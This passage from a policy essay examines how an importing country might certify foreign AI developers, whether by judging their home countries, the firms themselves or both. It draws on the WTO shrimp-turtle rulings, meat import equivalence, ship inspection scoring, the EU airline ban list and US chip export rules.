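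Equipping half the boats is much better than equipping none, as the majority argued. But it achieves only about a quarter of what equipping all of them would, which supports Newman. For AI, the comparison matters most for harms that any one careless developer could cause. A criminal whom A turns away can try another developer in the same country. A's precautions still have value, but an importer that fears this kind of harm cannot rely on them alone.

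The evidence on incentives, at least in the short run, favoured admitting shrimp by shipment. In 2000 the Court of International Trade found that no country had cut back its national programme to cover only the boats that supplied Americans. Of the countries exporting shrimp to the United States, only Brazil and Australia were uncertified. But admission by shipment had been available only since 1998, and the lawsuits might have ended it at any time, so governments had good reason to keep their programmes.

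The full appeals court declined to rehear *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*. Judge Gajarsa, joined by Judge Newman, objected that the majority was allowing imports that the law plainly prohibited. The judges disagreed about what Congress had meant in 1989 and did not rule on what would be fair to foreign fishermen. A legislature that wants to let careful foreign AI developers into its market should therefore write that into the law.

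### Does trade law require a way in for careful firms?

Malaysia returned to the WTO in 2000 to challenge the new American guidelines. It objected that the United States was still setting conservation policy for other countries, and said that boats trawling for fish, not shrimp, were catching the turtles in its waters. But Malaysia had never applied for certification, and American officials told the panel that nothing in Malaysia's turtle programme would make certification impossible.

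The panel ruled for the United States in June 2001. It treated the ban on turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries as a separate fault that "required a specific solution", and found that the United States complied as long as it kept admitting such shrimp. On this view, an importer may certify countries, but it must also give careful producers in uncertified countries a way to export to it.

Howse argues that the WTO Appellate Body never required entry by shipment. In 1998 it cited the excluded shipments as evidence that American officials were applying the law too rigidly. In its second decision, *United States* (2001), it found the new scheme flexible enough because countries could qualify with programmes of comparable effectiveness. It did not list entry by shipment as part of the required flexibility, and it repeated that a government may, in principle, make access depend on another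 country's policies. Howse concludes that a rule based only on countries could be lawful if it took account of their different conditions.

Howse also suggests that the United States did not challenge the panel on this point because it was defending entry by shipment in its own courts, where a WTO ruling requiring such entry would have helped its case.

Howse probably has the better legal reading. The Appellate Body's general statements are hard to reconcile with a rule that country-based conditions always need an exception for individual firms. But the scheme it reviewed in 2001 offered both flexible certification of countries and a route for individual firms, so it did not have to decide whether the first would have been enough alone. A government that gave careful firms no way to qualify on their own would be taking a legal risk, and its lawyers would have to explain why it turned away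 a product that met its own standard.

The 2001 decision also gave importing countries more leeway. The United States had to make serious efforts to negotiate with Malaysia, comparable to those it had made in the Americas, but it did not have to reach an agreement. Requiring one would have given every negotiating partner a veto. Howse reads this duty narrowly, as a ban on negotiating with some affected countries and ignoring others. A country importing AI would repeat the American mistake if it offered recognition talks only to its allies.

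### From shrimp to AI models

Both disputes were about goods, but much of the AI trade is probably in services. A robot with a model inside is a good, while a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which comes under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services. Governments have not settled how to classify downloaded software, and model weights would raise the same question.

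The classification affects A's chances. Under the services agreement, governments must generally treat foreign countries alike, but they must treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than domestic ones only in sectors where they have promised to. The agreement has no exception for natural resources, so an importer would more likely rely on the exception for measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. Howse notes that older GATT panels took "necessary" to mean that no less restrictive measure would do, though later decisions were more flexible. If A could show that an audit would protect the public as effectively as a ban, the importer would struggle to call the ban necessary, so the quality of audits would matter legally as well as ethically.

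Trade law could also be a problem for an importer that judges individual firms. The gasoline panel held that GATT does not allow worse treatment of an imported product because of the characteristics of its producer. If two developers sell equally safe models and the importer bars one model because its developer guards the weights badly, that developer's government could argue that the products are the same. Howse thinks later decisions leave room for rules about how producers work, provided they do not disadvantage imports as a group. The services agreement leaves more room for such rules, because it compares suppliers as well as services. Under either agreement, the importer would be safest if it applied the same standard to its own developers.

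Trager and colleagues discuss trade law in an appendix to their proposal for certifying states. Their import ban would face the shrimp objection directly, since it makes no exception for firms like A. It would be less one-sided than the American rule, because an international body would assess every state against shared standards. That answers the complaint that one country is imposing its own laws on others, but the ban would still apply to A.

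Governments can also avoid this argument by invoking national security. Both trade agreements let a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel decided in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects such review. A government could plausibly invoke the exception against developers in a hostile state that might order them to plant a hidden weakness in a model. It would be much harder to invoke against A if the only problem were that A's friendly government had not yet passed a law.

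Even a strong case might not get A a binding ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty body, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

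A also cannot bring a WTO case, since only governments can. It would have to persuade the government whose weak law caused the problem to bring one. That government might have other priorities, or might not want a panel to examine how it regulates AI. The importing country's courts may be more useful to A, if that country's law gives foreign developers a right to apply for certification, to receive reasons for the decision and to appeal it.

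### When certification is itself the barrier

Individual certification is also unfair if only rich developers can afford it. Much of the cost of an audit does not depend on how much the developer earns. If certification cost €2 million a year, for example, it would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of one certificate, as a share of revenue | Cost if five importers each require their own |
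| --- | --- | --- |
| €10 million | 20% | 100% |
| €100 million | 2% | 10% |
| €10 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The right to apply for its own certificate is worth very little to a small developer that can't afford the audit. A finding about its whole country would suit it better, provided the country passed, because it could then sell abroad without paying for its own certificate. Certifying firms individually is therefore not always fairer to them. It helps careful developers in weakly regulated countries if they can afford an audit, but it may hurt small developers in strongly regulated countries if it replaces a certificate that covered the whole country.

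An importer could charge fees in proportion to revenue. To cover the €6 million cost of certifying all three developers in the table, it would charge each about 0.06% of its revenue. The smallest would pay about €6,000 and the largest €5.9 million, nearly three times the cost of its own certificate. The largest might object to paying for its rivals, but it could easily afford the fee. The EU AI Act already calls for lower fees for small companies when outside bodies assess certain high-risk systems. Importers could also accept one another's audits, which would cut the smallest developer's cost of certification in five markets from 100% of its revenue to 20%.

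Charging small developers lower fees is easier to defend than holding them to lower standards. A small company can release a dangerous model, especially if it starts from weights that someone else has published. If the importer exempted small developers from testing, a careless firm could also split itself up to qualify.

Poorer countries face a similar problem when an importer judges governments. A turtle excluder device cost as little as $200, according to Newman. But governments also had to write regulations, enforce them credibly and get the devices onto hundreds or thousands of boats, as the 1998 ruling pointed out. AI safety tests may likewise be free to download, but a regulator that can tell whether developers use them properly is expensive.

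Letting countries choose their own methods would help. A poor country might reasonably ban the training of very large models instead of building an agency to supervise it, and the ban could count towards certification, as Pakistan's restrictions on trawling did. Several countries could also share a regulator, as some Eastern Caribbean states do for aviation, or leave the monitoring to an international body, as Trager and colleagues proposed.

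Importers can also offer training. By 2001 the United States had run workshops on the devices in Pakistan and Australia, helped Bahrain's government and trained technical experts from South-East Asia. Malaysia replied that it had no use for such help because its own programme already worked. If an AI importer taught foreign officials only to copy its forms and tests, the officials might learn little about the problems in their own countries.

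Poorer countries may also need more time, but an importer has to be careful about whom it gives extra time. In the shrimp case, the American scheme was discriminatory partly because it gave some countries three years and others four months. The 2001 panel nevertheless urged the two sides to reach an agreement that recognised countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities", so different deadlines can be fair if there is a good reason for them. An importer could link the deadline to a country's income or the size of its regulator, and publish the rule before anyone applies.

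A long delay is more dangerous with AI than with shrimp. Developers can release several generations of models in three years, and the last might be far more dangerous than the one the importer had in mind when it set the deadline. It would be safer to give a poor country three years to build its regulator and meanwhile pay for someone else to test its developers' models before they go on sale.

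## Designs that use both judgements

When a government pays to test a poor country's developers while that country builds a regulator, it is already judging both the firms and the country. It can combine the two judgements in three ways.

- An "either" rule admits a firm if its country qualifies or if the firm itself does.
- A "both" rule requires the country to qualify first, and then the firm.
- A weighted rule uses the country's rating to set how often and how thoroughly the importer checks each firm. The firm's own results then decide whether it gets in.

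The American shrimp scheme ended up as an "either" rule, since shrimp could enter from a certified country or as a turtle-safe shipment.

The earlier example of ten developers shows how these rules differ in accuracy. Four of the five developers in the strong-regime state are adequate, compared with one of the five in the weak-regime state. A check on a firm gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. For the weighted rule, suppose the importer moves some inspectors from the strong state to the weak one, which raises the error rate to 15% in the strong state and lowers it to 5% in the weak one.

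| Rule | Bad firms admitted | Good firms barred | Firms checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| "Either" | 1.4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| "Both" | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Weighted | 0.35 | 0.65 | 10 |

The "either" and "both" rules each make 1.5 mistakes on average, compared with one for checking firms alone, but they make opposite kinds of mistake. If admitting a bad firm does more than three times as much harm as barring a good one, "both" is the best rule in the table. If it does one to three times as much harm, the weighted rule is best.

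A second check on every firm would do better than the "both" design, admitting only 0.05 bad firms and barring 0.95 good ones, if its errors were independent of the first check's. They probably would not be independent, as with model tests and audits. The main reason to use a country's record is that it comes from a different source.

### Country first, then plant: American meat imports

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) requires both country approval and plant certification for meat imports. According to FSIS's *Determining Initial and Reinstating the Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, a foreign government applies and sends documents about its inspection system. FSIS then reviews them, visits the country, invites public comments and adds the country to a list. Within a listed country, only plants that the foreign authorities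 have certified may export, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

The country's system must be equivalent, meaning it protects consumers as well as the American one does. FSIS's *Equivalence Process Guidance* gives the example of a country that passed with different procedures for keeping dangerous *E. coli* out of raw beef. Each country must also update its evidence by 18 May every year, sending FSIS its current list of certified plants, its plan for testing meat for chemical residues and the previous year's results, according to FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*.

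The home government does most of the checking of plants, but American officials can still visit. They have assessed foreign plants since 1967, at first by inspecting the certified ones themselves, according to a Federal Register notice (2013). When FSIS accepted San Marino's system, it planned to review the certified plants there every year (FSIS, *Meat and poultry inspection*).

Judging the country can take many years, which is tolerable for meat but far too slow for AI. Lithuania first applied in 2004, for meat, poultry and eggs. FSIS began its evaluation only about eight years later, after Lithuania narrowed the request to meat in January 2012, according to FSIS's *Eligibility of Lithuania To Export Meat and Meat Products*.

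A favourable finding can also be narrow. FSIS approved China's system for processed poultry, but only for birds from the United States or Canada. When Food Safety Magazine reported the approval, no Chinese company yet had the certificate it needed to export. An AI importer could likewise accept a state's oversight of ordinary chatbots while still examining its oversight of agents.

It is hard to tell how much safer the country step makes American meat, because plants in unlisted countries send no meat for FSIS to compare. For AI, the weak point is the plant step, because the home regulator could wrongly certify Developer B, the careless firm in a state with a strong regime. The importer would need to check at least a good sample of firms itself.

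### Points for the flag and the company: port inspections

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, port authorities in Europe and Canada share inspection results and give every foreign ship a weighted risk score, which they use to decide which ships to inspect. The score depends partly on the country that registers the ship (its flag) and partly on the company that runs it. A presentation by the UK P&I Club, a ship insurer, lists the points that make up the score.

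| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag rated medium-to-high, high or very high risk | 2 |
| Flag rated medium risk | 1 |
| Poor record of the organisation that certifies the ship for its flag state | 1 |
| Poor company record | 2 |
| Detained in port at least twice in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk and gets more frequent and more thorough inspections. In the insurer's example, an oil tanker with a high-risk flag and a poorly performing certifier scores five.

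A bad flag and a bad company add equally to a ship's risk score. A 13-year-old tanker starts with three points, so it becomes high-risk if either its flag or its company is bad, even if the other is excellent. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a low-risk ship needs both a flag on the "white list" and a high-performing company, as well as a high-performing certifier and no more than five defects in any inspection over the past 36 months. A careful company with a bad flag can therefore keep some of its ships out of the highest risk class, but it can't get any into the lowest.

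The system works well for setting priorities. It uses results that inspectors already collect, and the database updates every night, so a bad inspection can change a ship's profile by the next day. It is harder to judge whether the system picks out the most dangerous ships, because inspectors will find more faults on ships they visit more often.

Copying the ports' scoring for AI would cause two problems. The ports grade flags by how their ships do in inspections, which makes sense when a flag covers many ships and companies. If a country had only one AI developer, a bad audit would lower the grades of both the developer and the country, and the importer would count the same evidence twice. The ports also grade each company against the regional average, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Company performance*. If all AI developers became careless, an average one would keep its grade,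 a problem that grading against a fixed standard would avoid.

### Banned countries with named exceptions: the EU airline list

The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Unlike the FAA, which rates only countries, it can ban a single airline or every airline from a country. In June 2026 it banned 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. It banned 126 of them because of findings about 16 countries. The rest were 22 Russian airlines and six from other countries.

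The European Commission (2026) lists exceptions for only one of the 16 countries, Angola, where TAAG Angola Airlines and a smaller carrier, Heli Malongo, are exempt from the ban. Every foreign airline that is not banned still needs its own authorisation from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, before it can fly to Europe. The EU therefore uses a "both" rule, with a few exceptions to the country requirement.

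Exempting one airline from a national ban can take a lot of work, as TAAG's case shows. The EU banned TAAG in 2007 and all other Angolan carriers in 2008. It let TAAG return under restrictions in 2009 and lifted those in 2019. By early 2025 EASA was watching the airline closely again because of unresolved safety problems. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025), an audit that April found one serious breach with 15 underlying faults. EASA started to suspend TAAG's authorisation but stopped in June after accepting the airline's plan to fix the faults.

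A second audit in April 2026 closed the serious breach but found 12 new problems, according to the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026). TAAG stayed under close watch. In June, EASA still approved TAAG's new Boeing 787-9 for flights to Europe, according to AFRAA's *EASA Approves TAAG’s Boeing 787 Operations to Europe* (2026). An AI importer that made an exception for Developer A, the careful firm in a weak-regime state, should expect to keep doing similar checks itself, because A's regulator would do little of that work.

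Checks on individual airlines also catch firms from countries that are not under a ban. Air Express Algeria applied for authorisation in June 2025. EASA refused because the airline could not prove that it had a training programme for its flight crews, and the EU banned the airline a year later. At the hearing, Algeria's regulator said all but one of the faults were fixed. The airline then said its repairs would take until the end of 2026, so examining the airline also gave the EU information about the regulator.

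Assessments of a national regime can also include checks on individual companies. When EU experts assessed Armenia's regulator in September 2025, they also visited two Armenian airlines. They found that the regulator's inspectors had filled in checklists without checking key requirements, and had certified a helicopter company using a checklist for aeroplanes. An assessor who had read only the regulator's files might not have noticed the skipped checks, because the forms were complete.

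Under one exception in the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, a banned airline may still serve Europe with aircraft and crews hired from an approved airline, and it may paint its own brand on the planes. The AI equivalent would be a barred developer selling an approved developer's model under its own name. An importer could reasonably allow this if the approved developer runs the service and can cut it off, but it would be dangerous if the barred developer could retrain the model.

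### Chips for countries, and more for approved companies

The closest case to AI is the export of chips that developers use to train models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced the first export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Each country in between faced a limit on computing power, but a company there could obtain more if it applied for approval and met security conditions.

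This design combines a country judgement with an individual route, and it uses quantities rather than a yes or no. Market access for AI developers could work the same way, with limited access for unverified developers only if they come from countries judged middling.

The approvals were never properly tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Allies and AI companies had already objected that it could make the industry less competitive, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule is therefore weak evidence of whether company approvals work, but it suggests that publicly ranking friendly countries harms relations with them.

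An older system of licences then governed these exports. Officials would generally refuse licences for China and other arms-embargoed countries, for Macau, and for companies with their headquarters or parent in any of them. They would generally approve other applications, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere needed licences too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences for 18 months, though American officials disputed that there had been a gap.

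The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. It extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there may end up elsewhere. It also covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent need no licence in the five added countries if the exporter files certain reports, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

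That exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than its conduct, although it looks like a judgement about companies. A Singaporean company with excellent security needs a licence, while an American-owned one next door with worse security may not. The Singaporean company can apply for a licence, so it is better off than it would be under a ban.

The United States worries about where a chip goes, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. But a developer can copy a model endlessly, so an importer could limit how many customers it serves but not how many copies exist.

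### Developers A, B and C under each design

Suppose that B's country qualifies, while A's and C's do not. C's country would probably fail an assessment because it lets C use a barely tested model at home. Suppose also that the airline-style design includes a separate authorisation for every firm, as in the EU.

| Design | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Either" | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted if the importer tests only the exported model |
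| "Both" | Barred | Barred if the importer's own check is good | Barred |
| Weighted | Admitted after heavy checks | Admitted, perhaps caught later | Probably caught |
| Country ban with exceptions | Barred until the importer names it | Barred if the authorisation check is good | Barred unless the importer names it |
| Tiers with approvals | Limited sales, then more | Unlimited sales | Limited sales, perhaps more |

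Under an "either" rule, A gets in because it can pass an audit. Under a "both" rule, officials reject A because of its home country, without examining its records. Under the weighted rule, A gets in but faces more inspections than a similar firm in B's country. With named exceptions, A depends on the importer's willingness to consider it, and 15 of the 16 countries under an EU airline ban have no exceptions. Tiers would let A sell a small amount immediately and apply to sell more.

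B does best under the "either" rule and under tiers, because nobody examines it when its country has a good reputation. A "both" rule would stop B if the importer's own auditors noticed that too many contractors can copy the weights, but would admit it if the importer relied on B's regulator, as in the meat system. Under the weighted rule, B gets light checks at first. These may miss the problem, but if one finds it, B's own record worsens and more thorough checks follow. An airline-style authorisation could catch B at the start, as it caught Air Express Algeria.

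Under the "either" rule, whether C gets in depends on what the importer examines, since only a thorough audit would find the second model. The "both" rule and the country ban keep C out because of its home state, without anyone learning about that model. Before granting C an exception, the importer would have to look for it. Under the weighted rule, C's poor country rating brings longer and more frequent audits, which are more likely to find the second model. With tiers, C could immediately sell its tested model to a few customers, and a careless approval would let it sell to many more.

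### What each design costs and rewards

Most of these designs cost more than checking firms alone. If checking a firm costs one unit and assessing a country costs ten, an "either" or "both" rule costs 25 units for the ten developers (20 for the two countries and five for the firms), while checking all ten developers costs ten. The weighted rule needs only a rough rating of each country, because a mistake changes how closely the importer checks a firm, not whether it admits the firm. If each rough rating cost one unit, the total would be about 12, plus any extra cost of the heavier checks.

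The "both" rule gives governments the strongest reason to regulate, and gives firms in qualifying countries a reason to be careful. But A has no reason to stay careful until its government acts. Under the "either" rule, B has little reason to be careful because its country's rating is enough to qualify it. Tiers have the same weakness in the top tier, although firms in the middle can earn more access by improving. Under the weighted rule, every firm gains from a good record. Governments gain less, because a better country rating brings only lighter checks.

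The "both" rule is the least fair to A. A country ban with exceptions is hardly better unless A has a right to apply and to get reasons for a refusal. The "either" rule and the tiers give A a way in, but A must pay for an audit that B can skip. The weighted rule is also unfair to A, but less so, because it checks both A and B, and only the extra checks on A depend on its country. This rule is easier to defend because A has no capable regulator behind it and so poses a greater risk.

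### Keeping pressure on the home state

Critics object that an individual route weakens a government's reason to pass a law, as it did for A's home state. The airline list gives mixed evidence on how much this matters.

Kyrgyzstan was on the list from October 2006 until June 2026, with no exceptions on the latest lists. Its reforms began only in 2022, and the EU was providing technical help by then or soon afterwards. Kyrgyz officials reassessed every airline in the country and cut the number of certificates from 21 to eight. This grounded weak airlines whether or not they wanted to fly to Europe, which an importer's checks could not have done.

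Angola has had an exception for its main airline for years and is still under a ban. Its regulator gave incomplete answers to four formal letters from the Commission in 2025, which fits the critics' argument. But Gabon once had exceptions for two airlines, and Moldova had them for three in 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Neither country was on the June 2026 list. A country with exceptions can evidently still get off the list, though three cases are too few to show whether exceptions slow reform.

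The Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to stay off the list. A report it adopted had already described the list as an effective deterrent after three years, according to AeroSafety World (2010). Both assessments come from the body that runs the list. The number of countries under a full ban has hardly changed, from 15 in November 2009 to 16 in June 2026, but a deterrent would mostly affect countries that never received a full ban.

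An importer that offers an individual route has several ways to keep some pressure on foreign governments to pass a law. The earlier example helps compare them. A's government gets 50 a year if it passes a law and 80 if it lets A qualify alone.

A higher fee for firms from weak-regime states would have to exceed 30 a year to change the government's choice, which is more than a third of the 80 that A earns from the market. A smaller fee that covers the extra cost of checking A is fair, but it won't lead the government to pass a law.

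Heavier checks protect the importer, but they also put little pressure on the government.

A time limit on A's certificate would give the importer regular chances to ask what the government has done. But if the limit is too short, A may not apply. If preparing for certification cost A 120 and access was worth 80 a year, A would lose 40 on a one-year certificate.

Closing the route after a fixed period puts much more pressure on the government to regulate. Suppose the importer closes it after three years. Over ten years, the government gets 240 from A's sales if it never regulates, 500 if it regulates immediately, and 590 if it waits three years and then regulates. A government that believes the importer will close the route on time will therefore regulate, but only after three years.

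The importer might not close the route, because doing so means expelling a firm it has just found to be safe, along with a product its own citizens use. The Commission has said it may reconsider the 2019 decision to free TAAG and Heli Malongo from restrictions, but in June 2026 it found no grounds to change the list for Angola.

Two other measures would be easier to carry out. The importer could penalise the government directly. The November chip rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system, but companies can still apply for licences. Or the importer could freeze A's access instead of ending it, much as the FAA lets airlines from a downgraded country keep their existing routes but not add any. A could keep selling models the importer had already examined, but could not release new ones there until its government passed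 a law. Existing customers would lose nothing at first, but A would soon fall behind its rivals and have a strong reason to lobby its government to pass the law.
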